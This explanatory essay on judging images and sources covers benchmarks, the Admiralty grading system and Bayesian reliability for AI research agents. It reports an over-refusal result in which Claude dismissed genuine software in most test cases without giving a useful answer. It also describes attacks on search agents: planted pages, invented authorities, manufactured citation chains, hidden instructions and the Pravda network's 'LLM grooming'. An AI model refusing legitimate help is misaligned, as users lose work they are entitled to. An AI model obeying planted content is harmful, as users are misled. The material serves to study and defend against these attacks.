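Agents have become good at working out roughly where someone took a picture. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins, who found that models had improved dramatically since 2023 at identifying where and when images were taken, but that people still had to check the results. Models can also detect contradictions. In a test Willison describes, Sam Patterson, a skilled GeoGuessr player, put false coordinates into image files. When he prompted OpenAI's o3 to read them, it flagged that they pointed to suburban Bangkok, while the photograph showed coffee country in the Andes.

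*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 models could locate street-level photographs. The models could turn, zoom and move through the scenes but couldn't search the web. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr's world championships, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a score equivalent to a guess about 207 km from the target. The human finalists' score was equivalent to about 70 km. The comparison is rough because the human score uses the better of two players' guesses, and the players had a map but only one minute per round.

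The models did worse when they had to look around for evidence. The best ones named the right street, city, state or country 62.5% of the time, but correctly found, read or counted nearby objects only 35% of the time. In a closer study of four models, the most common cause of failure was poor reasoning about where to go. Across all the models, almost half of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the agent never gave an answer. Not answering is a mistake in a game where any guess earns points, but in an investigation it may be better than naming the wrong town.

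Models become much less accurate when they have to locate an image precisely. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 77.2% of test images within 750 km, 45.5% within 10 km and 11.1% within 500 metres. *ERGeoBench* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models could infer broad geography but had trouble with fine detail, distances and keeping track of a scene across several views. Newer models may do better, but identifying the right province isn't enough to establish whether a missile hit a particular school.

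Much of the difficulty seems to come from visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image caused 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects caused 23%. Partly hidden objects were another recurring problem. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people do easily.

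The 73% isn't the share of errors to expect in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, more than half of the questions included an image, and another AI model classified the mistakes. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But geolocation depends on the kinds of details they got wrong, such as which side of the road a tower stands on or how many windows a building has. In 40% of the failures, the model was off by one or had a single detail wrong, which could be enough to match a video to the wrong building.

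Longer reasoning does little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models answered four versions of a question correctly on all four tries. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematics and similar tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision. A confident tone is also weak evidence that an answer is right. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

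Repeating a question can expose some mistakes. Roughly half of the points models lost were on questions they got right on some tries and wrong on others, and the rest were on questions they got wrong every time. An agent should ask about an important detail more than once, using separate crops of the image. If the verdict depends on a count or a direction, it should measure with a program where possible and show the marked image to a person. The models in the experiment had no tools, so these steps may help, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test them.

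There is less evidence on tracing the origin of images, and it is older. The chatbots that did badly in the Tow Center's test were models from 2025. An agent should open the page for each match that a search returns and confirm both the picture and the date, because a model can also invent a source.

### What courts require

In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires the party offering a recording to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. This is a low bar. The person who filmed the video, or someone who saw the event, can testify that it is accurate. For a security camera with no operator, a witness can explain how the system works and why it gives accurate results. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person vouch for some electronic records and copies in writing instead of appearing in court. After a judge admits a video, the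 jury can still decide that it is fake.

Courts also want to know what happened to a file after someone collected it. OHCHR's minimum for web evidence is the address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. It also recommends recording a hash, storing an untouched copy, working only on duplicates and logging everyone who handles the file. An agent can do most of this automatically, and should do it as soon as it finds an item, since posts often disappear. These records show that nobody changed the file after collection, but they don't show what happened to it before.

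Defendants already claim that genuine recordings are deepfakes. Diamantis and colleagues find that US judges have mostly been sceptical of these claims. In 2023 a Virginia appeals court noted that nobody had offered evidence to question the video in its case. Legal scholars have proposed stricter rules, such as letting only the judge decide whether digital media are authentic, requiring an expert witness when there is doubt, and having lawyers find the person who made the recording.

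The committee that writes the federal evidence rules has drafted its own proposal, Rule 901(c). A party that called a recording an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence, beyond a bare denial, for a jury to reasonably agree. The other side would then have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 sets now. In May 2025 the committee decided to hold the proposal in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, so an agent helping with a US case should check whether that has changed.

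## Grading the source and the item separately

An agent that has traced a recording to a person or organisation still has to decide how far to rely on them. Established news agencies publish mistakes, and accounts that have posted hoaxes sometimes post genuine footage. To account for this, intelligence services give each report two grades. The source reliability grade reflects how far to trust the source in general, given its record, access and motives. The information credibility grade reflects how believable the item itself is, whoever supplied it.

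### The Admiralty system

The best-known version, which NATO also uses, is often called the Admiralty code because it began in British naval intelligence. Graders give the source a letter and the item a number. The table shortens the wording of a US Army field manual, whose source grades appear in *Intelligence source and information reliability*.

| Letter | Source | Number | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
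| A | Reliable: no doubts and a completely reliable history | 1 | Confirmed: logical, consistent with other information and supported by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly accurate history | 2 | Probably true: logical and consistent, but unconfirmed |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, but some accurate information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: reasonably logical and agrees with some other information |
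| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, but some accurate information in the past | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible but not logical, with nothing to compare it with |
| E | Unreliable: a history of inaccurate information | 5 | Improbable: illogical and contradicted by other information |
| F | Unknown: too little information to judge | 6 | Unknown: no basis for a judgment |

F and 6 mean only that the grader lacks information, so they are not the worst grades. A grade of 1 requires independent sources, and establishing their independence takes separate work. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an introductory guide, gives B2 as an example. An analyst who sees that grade knows before reading the report that the source has a strong record and that the item fits other reporting, but that nobody has independently confirmed it.

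Three invented reports about the school strike show how the grades work:

- An anonymous channel that often passes off old footage as new reports that ambulances took injured children to the nearest hospital. That is what anyone would expect after such a strike, and it fits other reports. The grade is E2.
- A news agency with a mostly accurate record reports that the school was empty when the missile hit. This contradicts strong evidence that more than 150 people died, so the grade is B5. Before rejecting the report, the agent should check whether the agency meant a different building or whether a translator made a mistake.
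- An account that someone opened this week says that a second missile landed in a field without exploding. The agent knows nothing about the account and has no pictures or reports of the field, so the grade is F6.

A single grade of "doubtful" would hide the differences between these reports, which need different follow-up. The agent should look for a better source for the ambulances, ask how the news agency learned that the school was empty, and look for any information it can find about the field. Separate grades also protect against a habit that Pangea Research's *source reliability and information* describes, in which an analyst's opinion of a source automatically becomes their opinion of the item. The analyst won't notice, because it "will feel like good judgment".

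A source's letter grade should depend on the subject. Iran's education ministry may deserve a B on how many pupils a school had and a D on who attacked it. This follows from Fricker's point that a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is trustworthy about a particular statement.

### How analysts use the grades

NATO's rules treat the grades for source and item as independent, but analysts struggle to judge them separately. When Baker, McKendry and Mace examined grades from a US Army exercise in 1968, nearly nine in ten were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. Reliable sources tend to supply credible information, so some matching is to be expected, but officers who judged the item on its own merits would surely have produced more mismatched pairs such as B4 and D2.

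Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is so common partly because it presents the source as trustworthy and the information as useful without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical. An officer who expects to answer for the grade later may therefore choose B2 regardless of the evidence.

Readers also disagree about what the grades mean. Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army officers to turn them into probabilities. Their answers varied widely, and the number grade influenced them more than the letter grade did. In two experiments with 25 and 27 professional analysts, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) found that as the two grades diverged, analysts agreed less with one another and were less consistent when they judged the same combination again. The groups were small, but the results suggest that analysts interpret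 the grades less reliably in cases like E2 and B5, which are the reason for having two scales.

Part of the trouble is vague wording. The descriptions of C and D differ only in whether the doubts are "significant", and one reader may take a "mostly" accurate history to mean 60% and another 95%. The number has a separate weakness, because items get better numbers when they agree with what analysts already believe. A true report that overturns the accepted account may therefore start as a 5.

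Irwin and Mandel would replace the fixed scales with flexible guidelines. Evaluators would state a numerical probability that the information is accurate, while collectors and analysts would work together and revise their judgments as new information arrives. An agent can do all of this with little effort. It can give a probability with a sentence of reasons, and reconsider the grade whenever it learns something about the source. It can also supply the Admiralty letters if its users work with them.

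### Turning grades into probabilities

Software that combines many graded reports needs numbers, and a simple conversion shows what it has to assume. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability r, whichever answer is true. When the source reports that something happened, the likelihood ratio is r / (1 − r). The agent uses the item's number to set the prior, and then:

posterior odds = prior odds × r / (1 − r)

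Suppose a B source is right 80% of the time and an E source 50%, and that an item graded 2 has a prior of 70% and an item graded 5 a prior of 5%. The B source has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the news agency's report of an empty school rises from 5% to about 17%. The E source has a ratio of 1, so the ambulance story stays at 70%. An agent should therefore believe the poor source's plausible report much more than the good source's implausible one. If a source were wrong more than half the time, its ratio would be below 1, and a claim would become less likely when that source reported it.

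The conversion assumes that every B source is equally accurate, and that a source is as likely to be wrong when the answer is yes as when it is no. It also assumes that the grader chose the number without thinking about the source. If an item got a 2 partly because a respected agency published it, the calculation counts the agency's reputation twice. The most dangerous assumption is that sources make mistakes at random, because a liar chooses when to give false information.

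### Learning reliability from a record

An agent can estimate r from a source's past reports by starting with a prior over all possible values of r and updating it on the reports it has checked. This is better than using the fraction that were right, which would give 90% to a source that was right in 18 of 20 reports but 100% to a source that was right in its only report.

With a uniform prior, every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. If the reports are independent, the chance of 18 right and 2 wrong is proportional to r¹⁸(1 − r)². The probability that the next report will be right is the average of r, weighted by that expression:

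∫ r¹⁹(1 − r)² dr / ∫ r¹⁸(1 − r)² dr = (18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19/22 ≈ 86%

A source that has been right s times in n gets an estimated accuracy of (s + 1) / (n + 2). A source with no record gets 50%, and one that has been right once in one attempt gets 67%. Even after 20 reports, there is a 95% probability that the source's true rate lies between about 70% and 97%, a range wide enough to include sources that most graders would put in different classes.

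A uniform prior is rarely the best choice if the agent knows something about similar sources. If accounts of this kind are right about 30% of the time, the agent could begin as though it had already seen 3 correct reports and 7 false ones. The same record then gives (18 + 3) / (20 + 10), or 70%.

### Records built to deceive

The formula works only if the next report is like the earlier ones. Suppose a channel posts 200 correct local weather reports and then a video of a missile. The formula gives 201/202, or 99.5%. But an honest channel and a patient deceiver would both get the weather right, so each correct weather report has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of honesty. The agent has learned only that the channel can report the weather accurately.

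Spies have long built a record of accuracy by sending true reports, so that a later lie would be believed. Juan Pujol, a double agent whom the British called Garbo, radioed his German controllers in June 1944 that the invasion fleet had sailed for Normandy. The message was true, and the British had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. Three days later Pujol told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. They kept strong forces there for weeks.

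A forger who runs enough accounts can also get a good record by luck. With 1,024 accounts and ten yes-or-no events, such as football matches, the forger has half the accounts predict each outcome of the first event. For each later event, the forger splits the accounts that have been right so far in the same way. After ten events, one account has a perfect record, and the formula gives it 11/12, or 92%. The forger then deletes the rest. Language models make it easy to give every account its own writing style.

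An agent should therefore count mainly the reports on which a deceiver would have behaved differently. These are on disputed subjects, made before the truth was widely known, where the source had something to gain by lying and someone else later confirmed the report. Reports that embarrassed the source's own side are especially useful. If only three of the weather channel's posts meet this standard and all three were right, its score is 4/5, or 80%. The agent should also check web archives for deleted mistakes, because sources choose what to leave on their own pages.

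### Checks for deception

A record can't show whether a source is lying this time. In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson, who both worked at the CIA, give analysts a checklist for deciding when to suspect deception. Adapted for an agent, its main questions are:

- Motive: who would gain if the agent or its user believed this?
- Means: could they have produced the item, including any details that are hard to fake?
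- Opportunity: could they have got the item to the agent, for example by publishing a page that its searches would find?
- Past practice: have they deceived people in this way before?
- Control over the source: could they decide what the source sees, says or leaves out?

In the school case, the last question applies to witnesses as well as officials. Residents who speak to a foreign reporter may be afraid to contradict their government, so ten matching interviews could all reflect the same pressure. The agent should ask the same questions about American officials. Suspicious answers, like a motive alone, are a reason to check further, but they can't show that an item is false.

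American intelligence agencies made a serious mistake by failing to check whether a source had access to the information he reported. In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany and told its intelligence service that he had helped to build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Americans gave him the code name Curveball. The Germans controlled who could question him, and American intelligence officers did not do so before the Iraq war. The US Defense Intelligence Agency nonetheless circulated almost 100 reports of what he had told the Germans. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council.

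The presidential commission that reviewed the failure in 2005 found that analysts had believed him largely because his account was detailed and technically plausible. Those qualities justify a good number for the item, but they have little to do with the letter for the source, which depended on whether he had been where he said he was. After the war, investigators learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the laboratories. There was also evidence against the item itself, because satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put the wall there to deceive them. He admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

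Agents often meet sources they can't question, such as an unnamed official in a newspaper report. The newspaper may deserve a B, but the official gets an F unless the article explains how the official could know. The agent should record both grades, because a reader who sees only the B will assume someone has checked the official.

### How AI models rank sources

Language models rank sources even when nobody asks them to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, and attributed the tables to fictional government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. They then measured how far the attributions changed the probability of each answer. Across 7,440 pairs, the models generally favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals.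 All 13 also tended to side with newspapers that had larger circulations and accounts that had more followers, even though forgers can buy followers.

This ranking is a reasonable starting point when an agent knows nothing else. But the models stopped following it when the weaker source's table appeared twice. When two social media users contradicted one government agency, each in a separate table, every model switched to the social media version, and the average preference moved by 34 percentage points. This was mostly due to repetition, since the preference moved by only 6 points when a single table named both users. Printing one user's table twice moved it by 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence. These models chose from fixed answers without reasoning first, and an agent that reasons may do better. The weakness still matters because search results are full of copied text.

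The names of real outlets have strong effects too. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning stories did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. According to Schuster and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2025) also found that political bias in the choice of outlets strongly influences which news articles models cite.

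A source's name can outweigh a visible difference in quality. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 agents search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, using 4,822 requests. They compared pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the agent favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. This fell to 19% when both sites were neutral and 2% when the sites were reversed. Distrust had a larger effect than favouritism, because agents passed over better items from avoided sites more often than they picked worse items from favoured ones. Choosing a hotel is different from deciding what is true, but an agent that judged evidence the same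 way would ignore sound evidence from sites it avoided.

Models also make mistakes when they rate outlets directly. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed three models the home-page text of 2,302 news sites and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard's human raters. The models recognised 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called a third of them unreliable. All three wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. When the models explained their ratings, they associated reliability with features such as a neutral tone and local news, which a forger can imitate. These are 2024 models, so their error rates are out of date, but a home page is still the wrong place to look for a source's record, and Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did better by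 leaving the site.

Simple instructions don't reliably fix these preferences. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, the preference changed little and sometimes grew stronger. More specific instructions seem to work better. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition but didn't remove it. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility cut the effect by up to 79%. Song and colleagues reduced source preference by supplying missing details about the items, or by prompting agents to resist their preconceptions about a site.

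Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor test of how it behaves. Schuster and colleagues compared the preferences models stated with the ones their choices showed in 195 combinations of model and source types, and in 38 of them the stated preference was the opposite of the actual one. Developers therefore need to observe which sources an agent selects.

A developer could keep the two grades apart by having one copy of the model grade the item with the source's name removed, and another grade the source without seeing the item. Song and colleagues found that hiding source names and addresses weakened the preference, which suggests this would help, but they didn't test it for grading evidence. The developer would also have to remove other clues to the source, such as a reporter's name or an outlet's usual phrases.

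### When someone borrows a good name

A source's grade is useful only if the item really comes from that source. Models can get this wrong. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. A model that doesn't recognise a genuine handle may also accept a false one that looks more like the name. Forgers can also copy a person's style. Mina (2026) recounts in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that Anthropic found one operator had given its model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate him. People who then received messages in his style didn't know they came from an impersonator using AI.

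A deception is harder to spot when a real outlet publishes an invented reporter. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped an Iranian campaign it named Bogus Bylines. The operators had invented seven writers, most of them supposedly American. According to Mina, they asked ChatGPT to revise articles to suit each publication's guidelines and to write pitch emails to editors. They also gave several writers biographies and social media profiles. Almost 100 articles appeared under the seven names. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of them.

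The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, received a column about the Iran war by one of the invented writers, Ervin B. Hoskins. It came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher thought the column suited his readers, and because he trusted PeaceVoice he didn't check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice later said it hadn't known either. Neither the publisher nor PeaceVoice had confirmed that the author existed, though both had good records.

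An agent that looked up Hoskins would have found earlier articles and matching profiles, all from the same operators. Other checks would have been more useful. The platforms displayed information about his accounts that pointed to activity in Iran. OpenAI's checking tool identified his photograph in the *Star* as synthetic, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*. Another of the seven names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

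An agent should apply an outlet's grade only to the parts of an article that the outlet checked. An editor who knows the reporter has usually reviewed a staff story. A post in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site where Hoskins also appeared, goes online without staff review. A column from an outside supplier falls between the two, and the agent should grade the author, the supplier and the newspaper separately.

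Hoskins deserved an F before the disclosure, however good the newspaper's record was, and an E afterwards. But as Mina points out, the arguments in such articles were not necessarily false. If a column cited publicly available figures on the cost of the war, the agent could check them, and their grade would not change when the agent learned that the author was invented. Only claims that rested on his word, such as a conversation he claimed to have had with a veteran, would lose their support.

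## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

An agent that found five of the Bogus Bylines articles on four websites might conclude that several writers agreed, although all five came from one group. Sources are independent only if their errors don't come from a common origin. An agent has to judge whether sources are independent before it treats a second report as confirmation or gives an item the top grade in the Admiralty system.

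### Why agreement is evidence

Reports are coherent if they fit together well. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that, other things being equal, coherence raises confidence in the reports when they come from independent and partly reliable sources.

Suppose two witnesses see a car leave a robbery. Each remembers its colour correctly 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, naming colours about as often as they occur on the road. A quarter of cars are white and one in a thousand is pink. If the car was white, a witness says "white" 70% of the time (60% from memory and 10% from lucky guesses). If it wasn't, a witness says "white" 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 7. For "pink", the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1,500, because witnesses rarely guess pink.

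| Colour reported | Probability before any report | After one witness | After two independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 70% | 94% |
| Pink | 0.1% | 60% | 99.96% |

A single witness who reports a pink car is less convincing than one who reports a white car, but two independent witnesses who both report pink are more convincing than two who both report white. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Two people who were guessing would almost never both choose pink. But if the second witness had repeated what the first one said, the probability that the car was pink would still be 60%, the same as after the first report.

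An agent can't rely on coherence alone to judge a set of reports. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann name three influences on how far to believe the reports: how reliable the sources are, how well the reports fit what the hearer already believes, and how well they fit one another. They prove that, under some general assumptions, no ranking by coherence guarantees that the more coherent set deserves more belief, even when the other two influences are equal. A forger who writes the whole story can also make every part fit. An agent therefore shouldn't use a coherence score as its confidence that a story is true.

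Philosophers also disagree about whether agreement can support a claim when no single report does. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that people have read too much into several theorems that seem to rule this out. In the odds calculation, at least, combining independent reports provides no support if each report provides none on its own. If an anonymous account would be equally likely to post a claim whether it was true or false, the post has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying a thousand such ratios still gives 1.

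### The cost of a small chance of copying

Suppose three websites report that a dam has cracked. Each had a 50% chance of reporting this if the dam had cracked and a 10% chance if it hadn't, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reports are independent, the agent multiplies their ratios to get 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

Now let c be the chance that all three copied one origin. In that case they stand or fall together, and the set is worth no more than a single report. The likelihood ratio for the three reports becomes:

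((1 − c) × 0.5³ + c × 0.5) / ((1 − c) × 0.1³ + c × 0.1)

The last column of the table assumes that the agent gave the crack a 5% chance before it saw the reports.

| Chance that all three copied | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the dam cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 87% |
| 5% | 24 | 56% |
| 30% | 8 | 29% |
| 100% | 5 | 21% |

A 5% chance of copying removes about four-fifths of the ratio because three independent false reports would appear together only once in 1,000 cases. Copying adds another five cases per 1,000 (5% of 10%), so it produces most of the false agreement.

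Agreement on an unlikely claim is also a reason to suspect copying. With these figures, seeing the three reports raises the chance that the websites copied one another from 5% to about 47%.

More reports don't necessarily help. With a 5% chance that all the sources copied, a fourth agreeing report lowers the ratio from 24 to about 17, and ten agreeing reports lower it to 5.2. Ten independent websites would all report a real crack less than once in 1,000 times, so copying is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement. More reports do help if the event is so public that every outlet would cover it, but the ratio still can't exceed 1 / (0.05 × 0.1), or 200. If the agent instead investigates the original three reports and reduces the chance of copying from 5% to 1%, the ratio rises from 24 to about 65.

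In real cases, often only some of the sources share an origin. If two of the three websites do and the third is independent, the agent has two pieces of evidence and a ratio of 25. Copying doesn't make a report false, so when 40 newspapers print the same news agency story, the agent should count it once and weight it by the news agency's record, rather than discard all 40 because they match.

### The Niger uranium documents

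Intelligence services mistook repetition for confirmation before the Iraq war. In October 2001 the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second report in February 2002 gave the supposed word-for-word text of the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, both reports rested on information from one foreign service, which many news outlets identified as Italy's. The extra detail in the second report was therefore not independent confirmation, though it could easily look like it.

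American intelligence agencies repeated the claim in their joint estimate of October 2002. The presidential commission that also examined the Curveball case found that the statement about Niger rested mainly on three reports from a single foreign service, a finding reproduced in *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005). In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of an Iraqi attempt to buy African uranium.

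According to a Senate report quoted by Talking Points Memo, the US government learned on 4 March 2003 that France, which had seemed to offer separate support, had based its initial assessment on the same documents that the US had given to UN nuclear inspectors. The inspectors announced that month that the documents were forgeries.

Britain maintained that it had other, credible intelligence. The Washington Times (2003) reported that at least one other service had supplied it, and that Britain couldn't share it without the supplier's permission. American intelligence sources thought the supplier was probably France. It is unclear whether that material was derived from the forgeries, and this restriction kept American analysts from finding out. An agent has the same problem when two newspapers each quote an unnamed official, because both newspapers may have spoken to the same person.

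The forgeries were crude, with mixed-up letterheads, confused dates and the name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier, according to The Independent. But American agencies didn't obtain the documents until October 2002, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* judged that until then analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq was seeking African uranium. A summary of a forged letter can leave out the letterhead that would expose it, so an agent should try to get the original even when several sources describe it in the same terms.

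Exposing the forgeries did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported that British and American inquiries in 2004 found the two governments might have had better grounds for the claim than most people believed. An agent that discovers several reports rest on a forgery should stop counting those reports as support for the claim but keep any evidence from other sources.

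### Manufactured agreement in search results

Someone who wants to mislead an agent can now produce matching reports on demand. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works with a test called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. Each of 13 models answered every question once with genuine Google results and six times with planted pages added, for a total of 308 cases per model. The planted pages recommended an invented product or service and filled either the top position or the top three.

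The table gives the adoption rate, which is the share of cases in which a model presented the planted recommendation as its own.

| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to recommend the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the same places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A search summary making a claim that the page doesn't contain | 1.2% | 2.3% |
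| One page by an invented institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An invented authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Overall, the models adopted planted recommendations in 13.4% of the attacked cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted none of the 264, GPT-5.4-mini adopted two, and Gemini-3-Flash adopted 83 (31.4%). The models almost always ignored hidden commands but did much worse against invented authorities and invented agreement, as one would expect from Schlichtkrull's argument about planted evidence.

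Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages for Gemini-3-Flash. When the pages appeared to come from separate sources, the adoption rate was 39% with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same institutional page two or three times made little difference, as did moving the planted pages down the list of results. Giving three sources more weight than one is sensible, but the model wrongly treated pages that looked different as having different origins.

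Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that exact repetition strongly influenced models. Chen and colleagues' agents, unlike those models, could search again and reason before answering, which may have helped them discount exact copies. Neither experiment suggests that models can recognise that three differently worded pages share an author. Other studies have produced conflicting results on how much the number of planted documents matters.

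Planted pages could change an answer even when the model didn't adopt the attacker's recommendation. Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0, for full agreement with a reference answer, to 1, for complete replacement by the attacker's claim. They counted a silent shift when the tested model didn't adopt the recommendation but its answer scored at least 0.3 higher than its answer without planted pages. With the citation chain, silent shifts occurred in 15% of the cases where the model didn't adopt the recommendation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight silent shifts despite its perfect score for resisting adoption. A user might see an invented product listed among several real ones, with no sign that it came from planted pages.

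Having an agent review its own answer is a weak safeguard. On the consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. A separate model that didn't know about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

Defences had mixed results. One prompt told agents to examine sources closely, treat web pages as potentially hostile and require two or three independent sources for a claim. It reduced adoption from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax-M2.7 and from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini still adopted about two-thirds of the recommendations backed by a citation chain. Three planted pages can meet a three-source requirement unless the agent investigates where they came from.

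Running the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, lowered adoption for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7. But for Gemini-3-Flash, adoption after a single page by an invented authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues didn't identify the cause. They recommend building checks on provenance, independence and citation chains into the system around the model, and using prompts as a supplement.

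The most resistant model also rejected genuine software. In a separate test, users asked for help choosing add-ons for OpenClaw itself. With no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases and gave no useful answer in any of them, while GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. But when three planted pages recommended an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it and gave the install command every time, while Claude always refused. Claude did not falsely reject software when the task only involved reading information, and in a small follow-up it rejected none of the other developer tools. Its false rejections therefore depended partly on the stakes and the product.

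These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers made sure the planted pages appeared in the results, but a real attacker would have to get them there. Every planted product was invented, so a model could also score well by recommending only brands it already knew. The comparison of one, two and three sources used a single model, and newer models may behave differently.

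### The Pravda network

Some websites seem to exist mainly for AI models to read. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of roughly 150 sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own stories. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* quotes a description of them as "seemingly independent websites". If an agent finds the same claim on a dozen of these sites, they may all be repeating a single statement by a Russian ministry.

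The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots more than people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models that chatbots use. The articles can reach a model through its training data or through a web search. Some developers now try to keep the articles out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of one model removed the network's sites, along with others under EU sanctions. An agent can still find the same pages through a search.

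Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories in early 2025. The chatbots repeated the stories in 34% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no answer in 18% (infoDOCKET, 2025). *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. Of 416 answers from four chatbots to 13 questions, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four of the 34 answers that cited the network used it to support a false claim.

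Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones and counting answers that repeated a claim even when the answers flagged it as disinformation. Their own test was small, used only English and took place on a single day.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the failures to data voids, which are subjects on which search engines find little reliable material, and see little sign of successful manipulation. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered. This counts against the idea that the network has corrupted models' answers about Russia in general. It is weaker evidence about the operators' intentions, because deliberately filling data voids would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create some data voids on purpose.

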